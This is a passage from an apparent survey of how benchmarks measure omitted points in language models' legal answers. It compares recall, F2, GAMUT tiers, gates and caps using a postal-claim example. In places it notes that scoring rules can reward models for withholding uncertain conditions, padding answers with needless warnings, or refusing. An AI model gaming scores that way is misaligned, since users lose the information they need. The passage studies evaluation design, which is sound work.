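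The published tables show whether a model made each type of error but not how often, so a model that left out a key fact once gets the same tick as one that did so in every answer. Even counts would not have given an overall omission rate, because the researchers examined only answers that had already scored badly.

### Absent items and incomplete items

In *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) report missing items separately. They tested 11 models on long professional tasks, two of them legal. In one legal task, the model reads the documents from a US civil rights case, about 114,000 tokens on average, and writes a summary. They worked with legal researchers for about 11 hours to develop a checklist of 26 items for this task, such as the filing date, the remedy sought, the rulings on important motions and the terms of any settlement. These items are details of a case, not conditions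 on a right, but the same method would work for preconditions.

The grading has an extra stage. A language model first goes through the summary and extracts whatever corresponds to each item, or writes "N/A" if it finds nothing. A second model then compares each extract with the same item in a summary written by legal experts. This produces two measures:

- *Coverage* is the share of items that the model's summary addresses at all, rightly or wrongly.
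- *Recall* is the share of items for which it contains all the information in the experts' summary.

Coverage ranged from 84.3% to 96.0%, so the models left out between 4% and 16% of the items altogether. Recall, the share of items conveyed in full, ranged from only 3.2% to 17.5%. GPT-4o-mini scored highest on both measures.

Ruan and colleagues conclude that models can produce text that looks complete but is inaccurate. However, part of the gap between coverage and recall comes from omissions within items. In one worked example from the grading model's instructions, which concerns the dates of all the court's decrees, the reference lists 17 dates and the model's answer gives 15, so the correct verdict is "no". The item still counts toward coverage because the answer contains some dates. For GPT-4o-mini, the 4% of items that are absent therefore understates how much is missing, while the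 82.5% that fail on recall overstates it by including errors.

The problem is starker in the other legal task, in which models wrote statements of facts from transcripts of child welfare hearings, using a checklist of 41 items. Every model addressed at least 99% of the items, but none had recall above 12%.

Smaller items would make omissions easier to see. If the key to the pedestrian's question had a single item called "deadlines", an answer that gave only the two-year limit would address that item. With a separate item for each deadline, a grader would have to record that the six-month limit was missing. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe current models.

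### Complete, partial and incorrect answers

Graders can also classify each answer as a whole. Kulkarni, Jhaveri and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase did this in *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) to test a system that retrieves passages from long legal and tax documents. One question asks for the potential tax characterizations of a financial product, so a good answer has to list all of them.

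The grading model picks out the claims in a reference answer that are needed to answer the question, then looks for them in the system's answer. It labels the answer "complete" if all are present, "partial" if some are missing and "incorrect" if any is wrong. The table compares basic retrieval, an earlier system for long documents called LongRAG, and the version of the new system with the highest recall.

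| System | Complete | Partial | Incorrect | Share partial | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval | 96 | 427 | 23 | 78% | 0.57 |
| LongRAG | 182 | 340 | 24 | 62% | 0.64 |
| New system | 200 | 334 | 12 | 61% | 0.67 |

The "share partial" column is close to an answer omission rate, but it is a minimum because incorrect answers may also leave something out. For the new system, the true rate is between 61% and 63%.

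The overall score doesn't show how often answers omit a required point, because a complete answer earns full credit and a partial one earns half. A system can score 0.67 with only 37% of its answers complete. A system that made no errors but left something out of every answer would score 0.50.

The difference between basic retrieval and the other systems suggests that many omissions occurred because the relevant text never reached the model in a usable form. The new system, for example, links footnotes to the passages they qualify, since footnotes in legal documents often contain exceptions. But the systems differ in several ways at once, and the comparison does not directly test legal preconditions. Experts supplied only 60 of the 546 questions and answers. Software generated the rest, and people then checked and corrected them. The necessary claims were chosen by a model rather than a lawyer.

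### Omissions inside a total score

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), the largest set of English-language legal rubrics, does not report omissions separately. It contains 500 legal tasks with 9,092 criteria, 10 to 30 per task. Lawyers based the questions on their own work and on what clients ask them, and 47% are from a non-expert's point of view. Each criterion tests one thing and is either met or not met. A second expert reviewed each task, and an independent expert then checked the final rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

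The best of 20 models scored 0.50 on the legal tasks and 0.37 on the harder half, with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in the lead. A score of 0.50 does not mean that half the required points were missing, because some criteria carry more weight, some deduct points for harmful or irrelevant content, and an answer that states the wrong deadline fails the same criterion as one that states none. One of the penalty levels also groups the two kinds of failure together as "errors or omissions".

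The benchmark scores "procedural correctness" separately, which probably includes many notices, deadlines and prior applications. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 Fast Reasoning by more than 10% in this category, though the two were closer overall. But this is also a combined score, so it doesn't isolate omitted preconditions. Because the questions and criteria are public, anyone could grade a current model, select the failed criteria that describe preconditions, and separate the points the model omitted from those it got wrong.

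Law exams offer even less detail. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,841 open questions from exams at the University of Zurich, each with a professor's model answer instead of a list of required points. Three LLM judges score each response against the model answer, and the lowest score counts. GPT-5 had the highest average, 70.2. The judges are instructed to penalize departures from the professor's reasoning as well as false citations, so the lost points cannot be divided between omissions and errors. Newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, took only the multiple-choice part.

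Human graders' comments can be more informative than their marks. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues had five advocates grade answers to the exam that lawyers must pass to file cases in India's Supreme Court. The graders did not know whether an answer came from a model or the top human candidate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three models, averaged 72.0 on professional ethics to the human's 72.4, but 68.4 on practice and procedure to the human's 81.6. The graders criticized the models for leaving out controlling precedents, including the leading case on curative petitions, which ask the court to reconsider a final judgment.

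The graders did not count these omissions, and their marks varied widely. The human's procedure paper received 69 from one grader and 98 from another. Marks for individual points would have shown whether the graders noticed different gaps or weighed the same gaps differently.

Results for the newest models mostly come from tests with fixed answers. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first in Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), which ranks models on a collection of legal reasoning tasks, with 88.6% accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 88.3%. A model can do well on such questions and still leave conditions out of an open answer, since choosing or confirming a point is easier than producing it unprompted. GPT-5.5, tested in DLawBench, is the most recent model with a result based on experts' lists.

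### Which unmentioned conditions belong in the key?

Every figure above depends on which points the lawyers put on the list. The hardest decisions concern conditions the user did not mention. Suppose the pedestrian writes only, "A mail truck hit me while I was crossing the street in Ohio. Can I sue?" The pedestrian has not mentioned an agency, a claim form, a date or a sum of money.

One possible rule is for the list of required points to leave out caveats about facts the user never raised, such as a driver being off duty or a pedestrian being a child. Otherwise, an answer could lose points for ignoring any number of hypothetical complications. The list would still include prerequisites for what the user wants to do, because the advice would fail without them.

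The user never mentioned the claim to the agency, but the rule correctly includes it in the key because it is a prerequisite for suing. If the key covered only what the user had raised, the answer "Yes, you can sue if the driver was careless" might receive full marks.

The two-year limit is harder to classify because the same condition can be worded as a prerequisite or a caveat. "Your claim must reach the Postal Service within two years" sounds like a prerequisite, while "If the accident was more than two years ago, you are too late" sounds like a caveat about a date the user never gave. The driver's employment can also be worded as a prerequisite ("the driver must have been a federal employee") or a caveat ("unless the driver worked for a contractor").

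Every condition can be phrased as either "you need C" or "you have no right if C fails," which are logically equivalent. Two lawyers could apply the rule in good faith and write different answer keys depending on which phrasing they used.

The test suggested earlier avoids this problem because it depends on what could realistically fail and what the user would lose, not on the wording.

| Condition | Could it fail on these facts? | What the user could lose | Include it? |
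|---|---|---|---|
| Written claim to the agency | Yes, the user is thinking of suing directly | The lawsuit | Yes |
| Definite sum | Yes, few people would think of it | The claim, if two years pass | Yes |
| Two-year limit | Yes, the user gives no date | The right to compensation | Yes |
| Denial, or six months' wait | Yes, the user may sue too early | The lawsuit | Yes |
| Six-month limit for suing | Yes, after a denial | The right to sue | Yes |
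| Driver was a federal employee | Possibly | Months spent pursuing the wrong defendant | If contractors commonly carry mail there |
| Proof of a representative's authority | Unlikely, the user seems to be acting alone | Little | No |
| Accident in the United States | No, it happened in Ohio | Nothing | No |

Some lawyers would leave the six-month limit out of a first answer, because it does not matter until the agency denies the claim. But the user may not come back to the chatbot after receiving the denial.

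The contractor question remains a matter of judgment, even among lawyers who agree on how many contractors there are.

### Narrow and broad keys

A narrow key contains only the points that nearly every lawyer would insist on, and a broad one also includes less likely complications. The main argument for a narrow key is that long answers bury the important points. The Indian advocates complained that answers were obscured by "slop", their word for paraphrases of basic principles, speculation about side issues and boilerplate disclaimers. In *PRBench*, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring models.

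A broad answer key can also reward padding. If an answer earns credit for each of 15 conditions and loses nothing for irrelevant text, a model scores highest by listing all 15 every time. Akyürek and colleagues limit this with criteria that deduct points for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

Shorter lists also take less time to review and give the grading model fewer chances to make a mistake. For these reasons, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes rubrics automatically, recommends using the fewest criteria that still separate good answers from bad ones and catch the relevant failures.

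The argument for a broad key is that users cannot ask about a condition they don't know about. They can lose a whole claim because of a missing sentence, whereas an unnecessary one takes only a few seconds to read. Shi and colleagues similarly say of their own rubrics that correct advice can still harm people if it lacks essential procedural guidance. A key that leaves out procedure would give such advice a high score and record no omission.

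The objection about length is weak for critical requirements, since the five procedural conditions on the postal claim fit into two sentences, but it is much stronger for the long list of statutory exceptions.

A key can give some points more weight than others. For *PRBench*, lawyers rated the importance of each criterion they wrote. The top level is for points an answer needs to address the question adequately, and the lowest positive level is for optional improvements. A key to the pedestrian's question could put the five procedural conditions at the top and the contractor possibility lower down, and deduct points for reciting the wartime and Treasury exceptions. Researchers could then count omissions only among the critical requirements and report the optional points separately. This would keep most of the benefit of a broad key without penalizing concise answers.

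### Keys written by models

Having lawyers write the lists is expensive, so researchers increasingly use models instead. *Rubricon* begins with a question and sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model. A language model drafts five rubrics, and the system chooses the one whose criteria best separate the stronger model's answers from the weaker model's. It then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones.

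Two of the steps that add criteria show how an unmentioned condition can be missed or caught. One step breaks the user's prompt into its explicit requirements and checks that the rubric covers them. For the pedestrian, this would yield little more than "says whether the user can sue". The other, called completeness probing, goes further:

1. A model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion in the current rubric.
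2. A reviewing model sees only the question and that answer, and looks for information that a high-quality answer would still need.
3. Another call to a model turns the relevant gaps into new criteria, unless the rubric already covers them.

At the second step, the reviewing model could add the claim to the agency to the key, even though the user never mentioned it. But the model would have to identify the condition unprompted, a kind of task that Chen, Chen and colleagues found difficult for models. If the reviewer and the model under test both overlook the definite sum, the key will omit it, and an answer without it can get full marks. Supplying the statute and the regulation should help, and the system can take reference material from experts.

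The system may also delete a valid precondition. For each criterion c, Tkachenko and colleagues calculate what they call the strong–weak edge:

e(c) = (share of stronger-model answers that meet c) − (share of weaker-model answers that meet c)

The system removes a criterion if its edge, the share of the stronger model's answers that meet it minus the share of the weaker model's, is below −0.10. A criterion that the weaker model's answers meet more often probably rewards the wrong quality, but if the criterion is a legal precondition, the stronger model may have omitted it. Suppose that two of five answers from the stronger model state the definite-sum requirement, as do two of three from the weaker one. The edge is 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, so the system deletes the criterion, although the law still requires a definite sum. This could easily happen by chance, since the system uses only five stronger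 and three weaker answers for each question. It could also happen systematically if a stronger model is more cautious or concise.

Tkachenko and colleagues also advise against basic criteria that any existing model would meet. Such criteria do not help rank models, but removing them raises the measured share of omitted points. The short answer to the pedestrian lacks two of five points, but it would lack two of four if the key left out the written claim because every model mentions it.

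These choices suit the system's purpose, which is to compare answers and reward better ones during training. On benchmarks including *PRBench*, its rubrics produced rankings of models' answers that agreed with those from experts' rubrics 9% more than the best alternative method's rankings did. But two rubrics can rank a set of answers identically even if one lacks a deadline. To find out whether a machine-written rubric contains the right preconditions, a lawyer would have to compare it with the law.

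## How missing points become an omission rate

Once a grader has marked which required points an answer contains, the marks can be turned into an omission rate in several reasonable ways. The choice of method can change which of two models, or even which of two answers, scores better.

### Two rates from the same marks

The *item omission rate* is the share of all required points that a model's answers leave out. The *answer omission rate* is the share of answers that leave out at least one required point.

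Suppose a model answers the pedestrian's question 100 times, and a grader checks each answer against the five procedural conditions. If 50 of the 500 required points are absent, the item omission rate is 10%. The answer omission rate could be anything from 10%, if ten answers omit all five conditions and the rest are complete, to 50%, if 50 answers omit one condition each.

If the model misses each point independently, the expected rate is between these extremes:

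answer omission rate = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Here m is the chance of missing any one point, and n is the number of points in the key. If m is 10%, 41% of answers to a five-point question omit at least one point, as do 65% of answers to a ten-point question.

A user who would lose a legal claim if even one condition were missing needs the answer rate, while a developer who wants to find out which conditions a model omits needs the item rate for each condition.

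Both rates depend on how the grader counts partial points. The short answer to the pedestrian, graded earlier, had one point present, two partial and two absent. Its item omission rate is 40% if partial points count as present, 60% if they count as half, and 80% if they count as absent.

The omission rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Harvey, a legal AI company, publishes a benchmark in which software agents write legal documents. According to *RRSI* (2026), which uses the benchmark, an agent that produces no document fails every criterion for it. Under this method, a model that refuses ten of 100 questions and omits 5% of the points in its other answers has an item omission rate of 14.5%, compared with 5% if refusals are ignored. Reporting refusals separately is clearer because a refusal is a different failure from an omission.

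Researchers also have to choose how to average across questions. Suppose a model misses two of five points on one question and one of 20 on another. Pooling the points gives an item omission rate of 12%, but averaging the two questions' rates gives 22.5%. *RRSI* pools Harvey's criteria, so tasks with longer rubrics count more. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, averages over questions instead.

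### Comparing tasks whose keys differ in length

A model that misses each required point independently 10% of the time would leave something out of 41% of its answers to five-point housing questions and 65% of its answers to ten-point immigration questions. A researcher who compared only these answer omission rates might wrongly conclude that the model is worse at immigration law. The effect is larger for long documents. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports that Harvey's benchmark has a median of 57 criteria per matter. With that many points, a model that missed each one independently 1% of the time would leave something out of 44% of its documents.

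Results from *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) show the same pattern. Practicing attorneys wrote its 413 questions on US law, which have an average of 9.4 criteria each. Thirteen models answered them using web and case-law searches. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion and its citations were valid.

| Model | Share of weighted credit earned | Fully correct answers |
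|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.0% | 12.6% |

These figures count both omissions and errors, and 4.3% of answers failed only on their citations, but they still show how much the two kinds of rate can differ.

Across all the models, 41.8% of answers were fully correct on questions with six or fewer criteria, but only 15.2% on questions with 13 or more. The number of criteria alone could explain this drop. A model that met each criterion 84% of the time, independently, would give fully correct answers to 42% of questions with five criteria and 10% of questions with 13.

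The independence formula is only a rough guide. For Claude Opus 4.8, with an item rate of 85.4% and a key of average length, it predicts that about 23% of answers would be fully correct, roughly half the actual figure. Variation in key length explains some of the gap, but the rest suggests that failures cluster in particular questions. Researchers should therefore count incomplete answers directly instead of estimating their number from the item rate.

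Researchers can compare tasks fairly by using keys of similar length or by adjusting for length statistically. Drozdov and colleagues adjusted for length when comparing questions that require reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions, with other questions. Models got 20.4% of the reconciliation questions fully correct, compared with 29.9% of the others. Key length does not explain this gap, since the reconciliation questions had slightly shorter keys on average (9.0 criteria against 9.5) and the gap remained after adjustment.

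### Recall and F2

The simplest score for completeness is recall, the share of required points that an answer gets right. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) calculates it for legal answers from counts of correct and missing points, and calculates precision from counts of correct and irrelevant ones:

recall = correct / (correct + missing)

precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

If nothing in the answer is wrong, recall is simply 1 minus the item omission rate. Recall alone rewards padding, so researchers usually combine it with precision. The F1 score gives the two equal weight, and the F2 score used in *InsufficiencyBench* favors recall:

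F2 = (5 × precision × recall) / (4 × precision + recall)

In terms of the counts, this is the same as:

F2 = (5 × correct) / (5 × correct + 4 × missing + irrelevant)

For the pedestrian's five conditions, an answer that omits one and adds nothing irrelevant has an F2 score of 0.83, the same as an answer that states all five and adds five irrelevant points. Under F1, one missing point lowers the score about as much as one irrelevant point.

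The number after the F in a score such as F2, called beta, sets how strongly the score favors recall. There is no standard beta for legal answers. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation Agent for Trustworthy Legal Question Answering in Judicial Forensics* (2025) uses 1.2, on the ground that legal answers need to be complete. This favors recall much less strongly than F2 does.

### GAMUT's tiers

Recall and F2 give a deadline that defeats a claim if missed the same weight as a minor detail. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in GAMUT, a Meta benchmark described in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*. It consists of 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, such as what a dish is and how to cook it, so its results are not evidence about law, but its scoring method could apply to any subject.

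GAMUT sorts required points into three tiers: Answer-Critical, for what a correct answer must contain; Valuable, for what improves it; and Context, for background. An LLM judge marks each point as met, partially met, missing or contradicted. Each tier then gets a score:

tier score = (met + 0.5 × partial − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partial + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The overall score is a weighted average:

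GAMUT score = 0.6 × Answer-Critical + 0.3 × Valuable + 0.1 × Context

If a question has no points in one tier, the other tiers share its weight.

A contradiction lowers the tier score much more than an omission does. Suppose the five procedural conditions are the Answer-Critical points and an answer states four correctly. The tier score is 0.80 if the answer omits the fifth, but 0.33 if it gets the fifth wrong, for instance by giving three years instead of two.

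The penalty is heavier because a confident falsehood can mislead someone more than an omission does. A user who has never heard of a deadline may still look it up, while one who has been told "three years" probably won't. But in either case, a user who misses the deadline loses the claim.

The penalty also rewards a model for omitting a condition when it is unsure. In the example above, stating the fifth condition raises the model's expected score only if the model is more than 70% sure of being right. Gringras suspected that a similar training incentive causes models to withhold medical information. Under GAMUT, the model has a better option if the judge gives partial credit for a statement such as "there is also a short deadline for suing after a denial, so check the date". That credit would raise the tier score to 0.90.

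The GAMUT score combines omissions with errors, so a model that omits more can still rank higher. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.1 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.8, although Opus left out 38.6% of the required points and Gemini 30.5%. Opus contradicted fewer points (2.6% against 5.9%), which more than offset its extra omissions. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues publish the rates for all four verdicts, so readers can look at the missing points directly. Even the best-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, left out 29.2% of the required points.

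### Two answers, each with one omission

A hypothetical example shows how these scores differ. Suppose the key to the pedestrian's question has six points. Five are the procedural conditions, all critical. The sixth is that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not allow *punitive damages*, extra money meant to punish the wrongdoer. A claimant who didn't know this would lose only the punitive damages.

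Answer A reads:

> The Postal Service must receive your written claim for a specific dollar amount within two years of the injury. If it mails you a denial, you have six months from the mailing date to sue. You cannot recover punitive damages.

Answer A leaves out the requirement to wait for a denial or for six months to pass. A reader could sue the day after sending the claim, and the court would dismiss the case, as it did McNeil's. Answer B, the 46-word summary quoted earlier, contains all five conditions but does not mention punitive damages. Neither answer contains anything false or irrelevant.

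| Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GAMUT score | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Recall on critical points only | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Weighted recall (critical points 3, lesser point 1) | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Pass only if all critical points are present | Fail | Pass |

Recall and F2 give both answers the same score because each omits one of the six points. GAMUT's weights rank them in the wrong order. With no Context points in the key, the weights become two-thirds for the critical tier and one-third for the Valuable tier. Answer A scores 0.80 on the critical tier and 1 on the Valuable tier, for a total of 0.87. Answer B scores 1 on the critical tier and 0 on the Valuable tier, for a total of 0.67.

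The point about punitive damages counts for more than any critical point because it alone carries a third of the total score, while the five critical points share the other two-thirds, at about 13% each. GAMUT fixes the weight of each tier so that a long list of minor points can't outweigh a few essential ones. This works as intended on an average GAMUT question, which has about six points in each of the top two tiers, but the postal claim has five critical points and only one Valuable point. On a legal key, a Valuable point counts for more than a critical one whenever critical points outnumber Valuable ones by more than two to one.

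Restricting recall to the critical points puts the answers in the right order. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) does something similar by splitting each reference answer into separate ideas, flagging some as core, and reporting "core recall". Weighting individual points instead of tiers also works. But with either method, Answer A scores at least 0.80, which would suggest a good answer to most readers.

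No choice of weights can fix this entirely. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines *failure score retention* as the highest score an answer can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. If a key has five critical points and no penalties, at least one carries no more than a fifth of the total weight. An answer can therefore omit that point and keep at least 80% of the score, even though missing that one point could lose someone the claim. With ten critical points, this minimum rises to 90%.

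Weights may also be wrong. With equal weights, several minor criteria can outweigh an essential one. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a response that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Expert-written weights are not always better. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria, though a language model playing a panel of personas judged which criteria were essential. The rubrics covered general professional and computing tasks, not law.

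### Gates and caps

The last row of the table is a *gate*, a rule that fails an answer if any critical requirement is missing. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a gate that passes an attempt only if it meets every criterion in the top two levels of importance. The benchmark also calculates a score with partial credit, but its public ranking shows only the pass rate.

The failure rate at a gate is an answer omission rate that covers only critical points and also counts answers that state a critical point wrongly. It still rises with the number of critical points, and a single grading mistake can change whether an answer passes. An answer that omits one condition counts the same as one that omits all five, so the item rate remains useful alongside the failure rate.

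Limiting a gate to important points can greatly lower the measured failure rate. In *Legal Research Bench*, about 73% of answers were not fully correct, but models failed at least one of the highest-weighted criteria on only 29.5% of questions. The other failures can still matter, because the highest weight goes to points such as the central legal conclusion, while lower-weighted criteria can require a specific statute or rule and could include a deadline.

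Researchers therefore need a written test of what is critical, such as the one for clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Under that test, an omission is critical if a competent doctor would plausibly act differently because of it, or if it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. Graders who cannot decide between two levels of importance choose the lower one. By this test, the requirement to wait before suing is clearly critical. The bar on punitive damages is less clear, because knowing about it might lead a claimant to name a smaller sum. Graders would get a clearer answer by asking whether neglecting the point would defeat the claim.

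The test should also be set before grading begins. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, recommends defining in advance which errors are serious enough to lower a grade, and by how much. It notes that examiners disagree about how to treat such errors.

A *cap* is a milder form of gate. The answer keeps its ordinary score up to a fixed maximum:

final score = the lower of the ordinary score and the cap

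Capping recall at 0.5 when any critical point is missing would lower Answer A's recall from 0.83 to 0.5 and leave Answer B's at 0.83. An answer that stated only two of the six points would still score lower than Answer A, at 0.33.

Medical researchers have made the most explicit case for caps. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) argue that good performance elsewhere should not compensate for omitting something critical to safety. They also recommend scoring completeness and correctness separately, which GAMUT does not do. In their draft rubric, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), an answer scores 2 out of 5 for completeness if it omits one critical component, and at least 3 if it covers them all. Answer B would therefore score above Answer A on the postal claim. Nobody has yet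 tested whether different graders would apply the rubric consistently.

They cite a small experiment as evidence for caps. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult medical cases. Clinicians wrote 184 criteria and weighted them from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority.

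That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Only ten criteria were trivial, and the models did about as badly on criteria of weight 3 and 4 as on critical ones. The researchers also kept only cases on which the models averaged below 60%, and one obstetric case accounted for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model failed. Some of these failures were errors rather than omissions, as when the models called a drug contraindicated in the obstetric case instead of weighing its benefits against its risks. The experiment still shows that an answer can do well on presentation and lack what matters most, which is enough reason to report critical points separately.

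### Scoring claims by their legal support

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, start mainly from the claims an answer makes, whereas the proposals above start from a list of required points. They argue that researchers should evaluate legal answers by *warrant*, meaning whether a legal authority supports each important claim in the user's situation. The authority must exist, be current and apply in the right jurisdiction.

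In the main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. An answer could say yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next provision, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The citation is real and on topic, but the answer is wrong for this user because it omits the exception. Someone who read it on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still possible.

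Taranukhin and Shwartz would also score whether the system gave the right kind of response. Depending on the question, that might mean answering, narrowing the answer, asking for a fact, warning, correcting a false premise or declining. An answer to a high-risk question would get no credit on this part if it stated an unsupported deadline or eligibility rule as settled law. The researchers would have to specify this veto before testing. Credit would be capped if the system refused when it could have supported a narrower answer.

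For omissions, the framework has a gap. Its risk-weighted error rate covers only the claims that an answer makes:

weighted error = (total risk weight of unsupported claims) / (total risk weight of all claims made)

Every claim in Answer A has legal support, so its weighted error is zero. The veto wouldn't apply either, because it requires an unsupported rule. Omitting the waiting period would lower claim recall, which is measured separately and isn't weighted by risk. The framework detects omissions well when they make a stated claim too broad, as in the appeal example. It would also need a veto for missing critical requirements to detect the omission in Answer A reliably.

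The labels were tested on six questions, each with three answers written by hand: one that applied the usual rule, one that refused, and one that gave a properly limited answer. Seven of the 18 answers were the right kind of response. These were the six limited answers and one answer for which the usual rule happened to be correct. All six refusals failed. Because the answers were written to fit these patterns, the results show how the labels work but not how often real models make such mistakes.

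### When strict grading goes too far

A grader who fails an answer for any omission gives useful answers the same score as worthless ones. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LegalScope*, where they asked models to argue for or against court rulings in 276 prompts based on Chinese judgments. An LLM judge scored each argument from 0 to 4 on its legal authorities, its compliance with the facts and instructions, and its reasoning. The researchers revised the rubric twice and compared each version's scores with a lawyer's scores for the same 200 answers, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

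| Rubric | LLM judge's average | Lawyer's average | Scores of 3 or 4 in the wider test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial checklist | 76.8 | 75.5 | 79.8% |
| Strict version | 56.3 | 75.5 | 40.0% |
| Final version | 71.3 | 75.5 | 70.2% |

The first checklist was too lenient and gave high scores to fluent answers that missed important constraints. A stricter version sometimes scored an ordinary omission like a failure to answer at all. The final version kept firm score limits for serious failures, such as arguing for the wrong side, and gave partial credit for other usable analysis. For example, an answer that cited no legal authority got 0 for its authorities but could still earn some credit for its reasoning.

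The initial checklist's average score came closest to the lawyer's, even though Han and colleagues had good reason to reject the checklist. Averages can match even when bad answers are scored too generously and good ones too harshly. Under the final version, the automatic scores still agreed only weakly with lawyers on individual answers, with a correlation of 0.31 with the average of two lawyers' scores across 280 answers. The recalibration therefore supports limiting severe penalties to severe failures, but it does not show that the final rubric penalizes the right answers.

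*LegalScope* also lists "condition omission" as a recurring type of failure, such as leaving out fault, causation or the burden of proof. It does not report how often such omissions occurred.

### Charging for needless warnings

Answer A fails a gate on critical requirements, but the gate also creates an incentive to list everything. Answer C states all six points in the key, then recites 12 exceptions that the pedestrian's facts already rule out, such as those for wartime combat and injuries abroad. It has perfect recall and passes the gate. It also gets a perfect GAMUT score, because GAMUT does not penalize true but irrelevant statements. Answer C therefore scores at least as well as Answer B on all three measures, even though Answer B is much shorter and easier to use.

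F2 does penalize Answer C for the 12 exceptions, scoring it 0.71. But Answer A scores higher, at 0.86, even though it would get the user's case dismissed. Applying the gate first solves this, because Answer A fails and F2 then ranks B (0.86) above C (0.71). Researchers could set the penalty for needless warnings separately from the penalty for a fatal omission.

*Legal Research Bench* has no such penalty, and most of the models' answers were much longer than the experts' reference answers, which averaged 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. In the published examples, models discussed undisputed legal elements and background that the question didn't require. Models that wrote more tended to get more answers fully correct, but GPT-5.5 came second with only about 990 words per answer.

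Jiang and colleagues' draft rubric scores efficiency separately from completeness and does not penalize explanations needed for safety or to express uncertainty. A simple word count would penalize those explanations along with the padding.

Models can also err by asking needless questions. In LexPilot, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could tell complete consultations from incomplete ones, and averaged the F1 scores for the two types. With equal numbers of each, a model that always said something was missing would recognize every incomplete consultation but score only 0.33. The best models scored just under 0.73.

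Before penalizing needless warnings, someone has to decide which ones are needless, and this is as difficult as deciding which points belong in the key. A grader who penalized a borderline warning, such as the one about contractors, would teach models to leave out information that some users need. Where lawyers disagree about a warning, the safest rule is to give it neither credit nor a penalty.

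## Whether graders notice what is missing

Every omission rate depends on graders noticing what an answer leaves out. Unlike a wrong deadline, a missing one leaves no sentence to check, so a grader who doesn't think of the six-month limit for suing will mark a fluent answer as complete.

Researchers test graders with *planted omissions*. They remove one required point from a sound text and check whether the grader flags the altered text. The *detection rate* is the share of flawed texts that the grader flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound texts that it flags. Both rates are needed, because a grader that flags every text has a perfect detection rate. The most careful of these tests come from medicine and simple text comparison, not law.

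### Finding deleted lines with both versions in view

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about the easiest version of the task. Each model received a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and proposed software changes. A short program could solve every case by comparing the two versions line by line.

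The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for five of the models.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Software changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

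The researchers then inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines. The three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on software changes. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between noticing insertions and noticing deletions, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in software even to someone who has not seen the original.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. That is a bad sign for using them to grade legal answers, where the typical flaw is one missing condition in an otherwise good text.

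Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which most language models draw on earlier text. Each token in the input has a key, which is a list of numbers used for matching, and the model compares these keys with a query from the position it is working on. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight on token i is:

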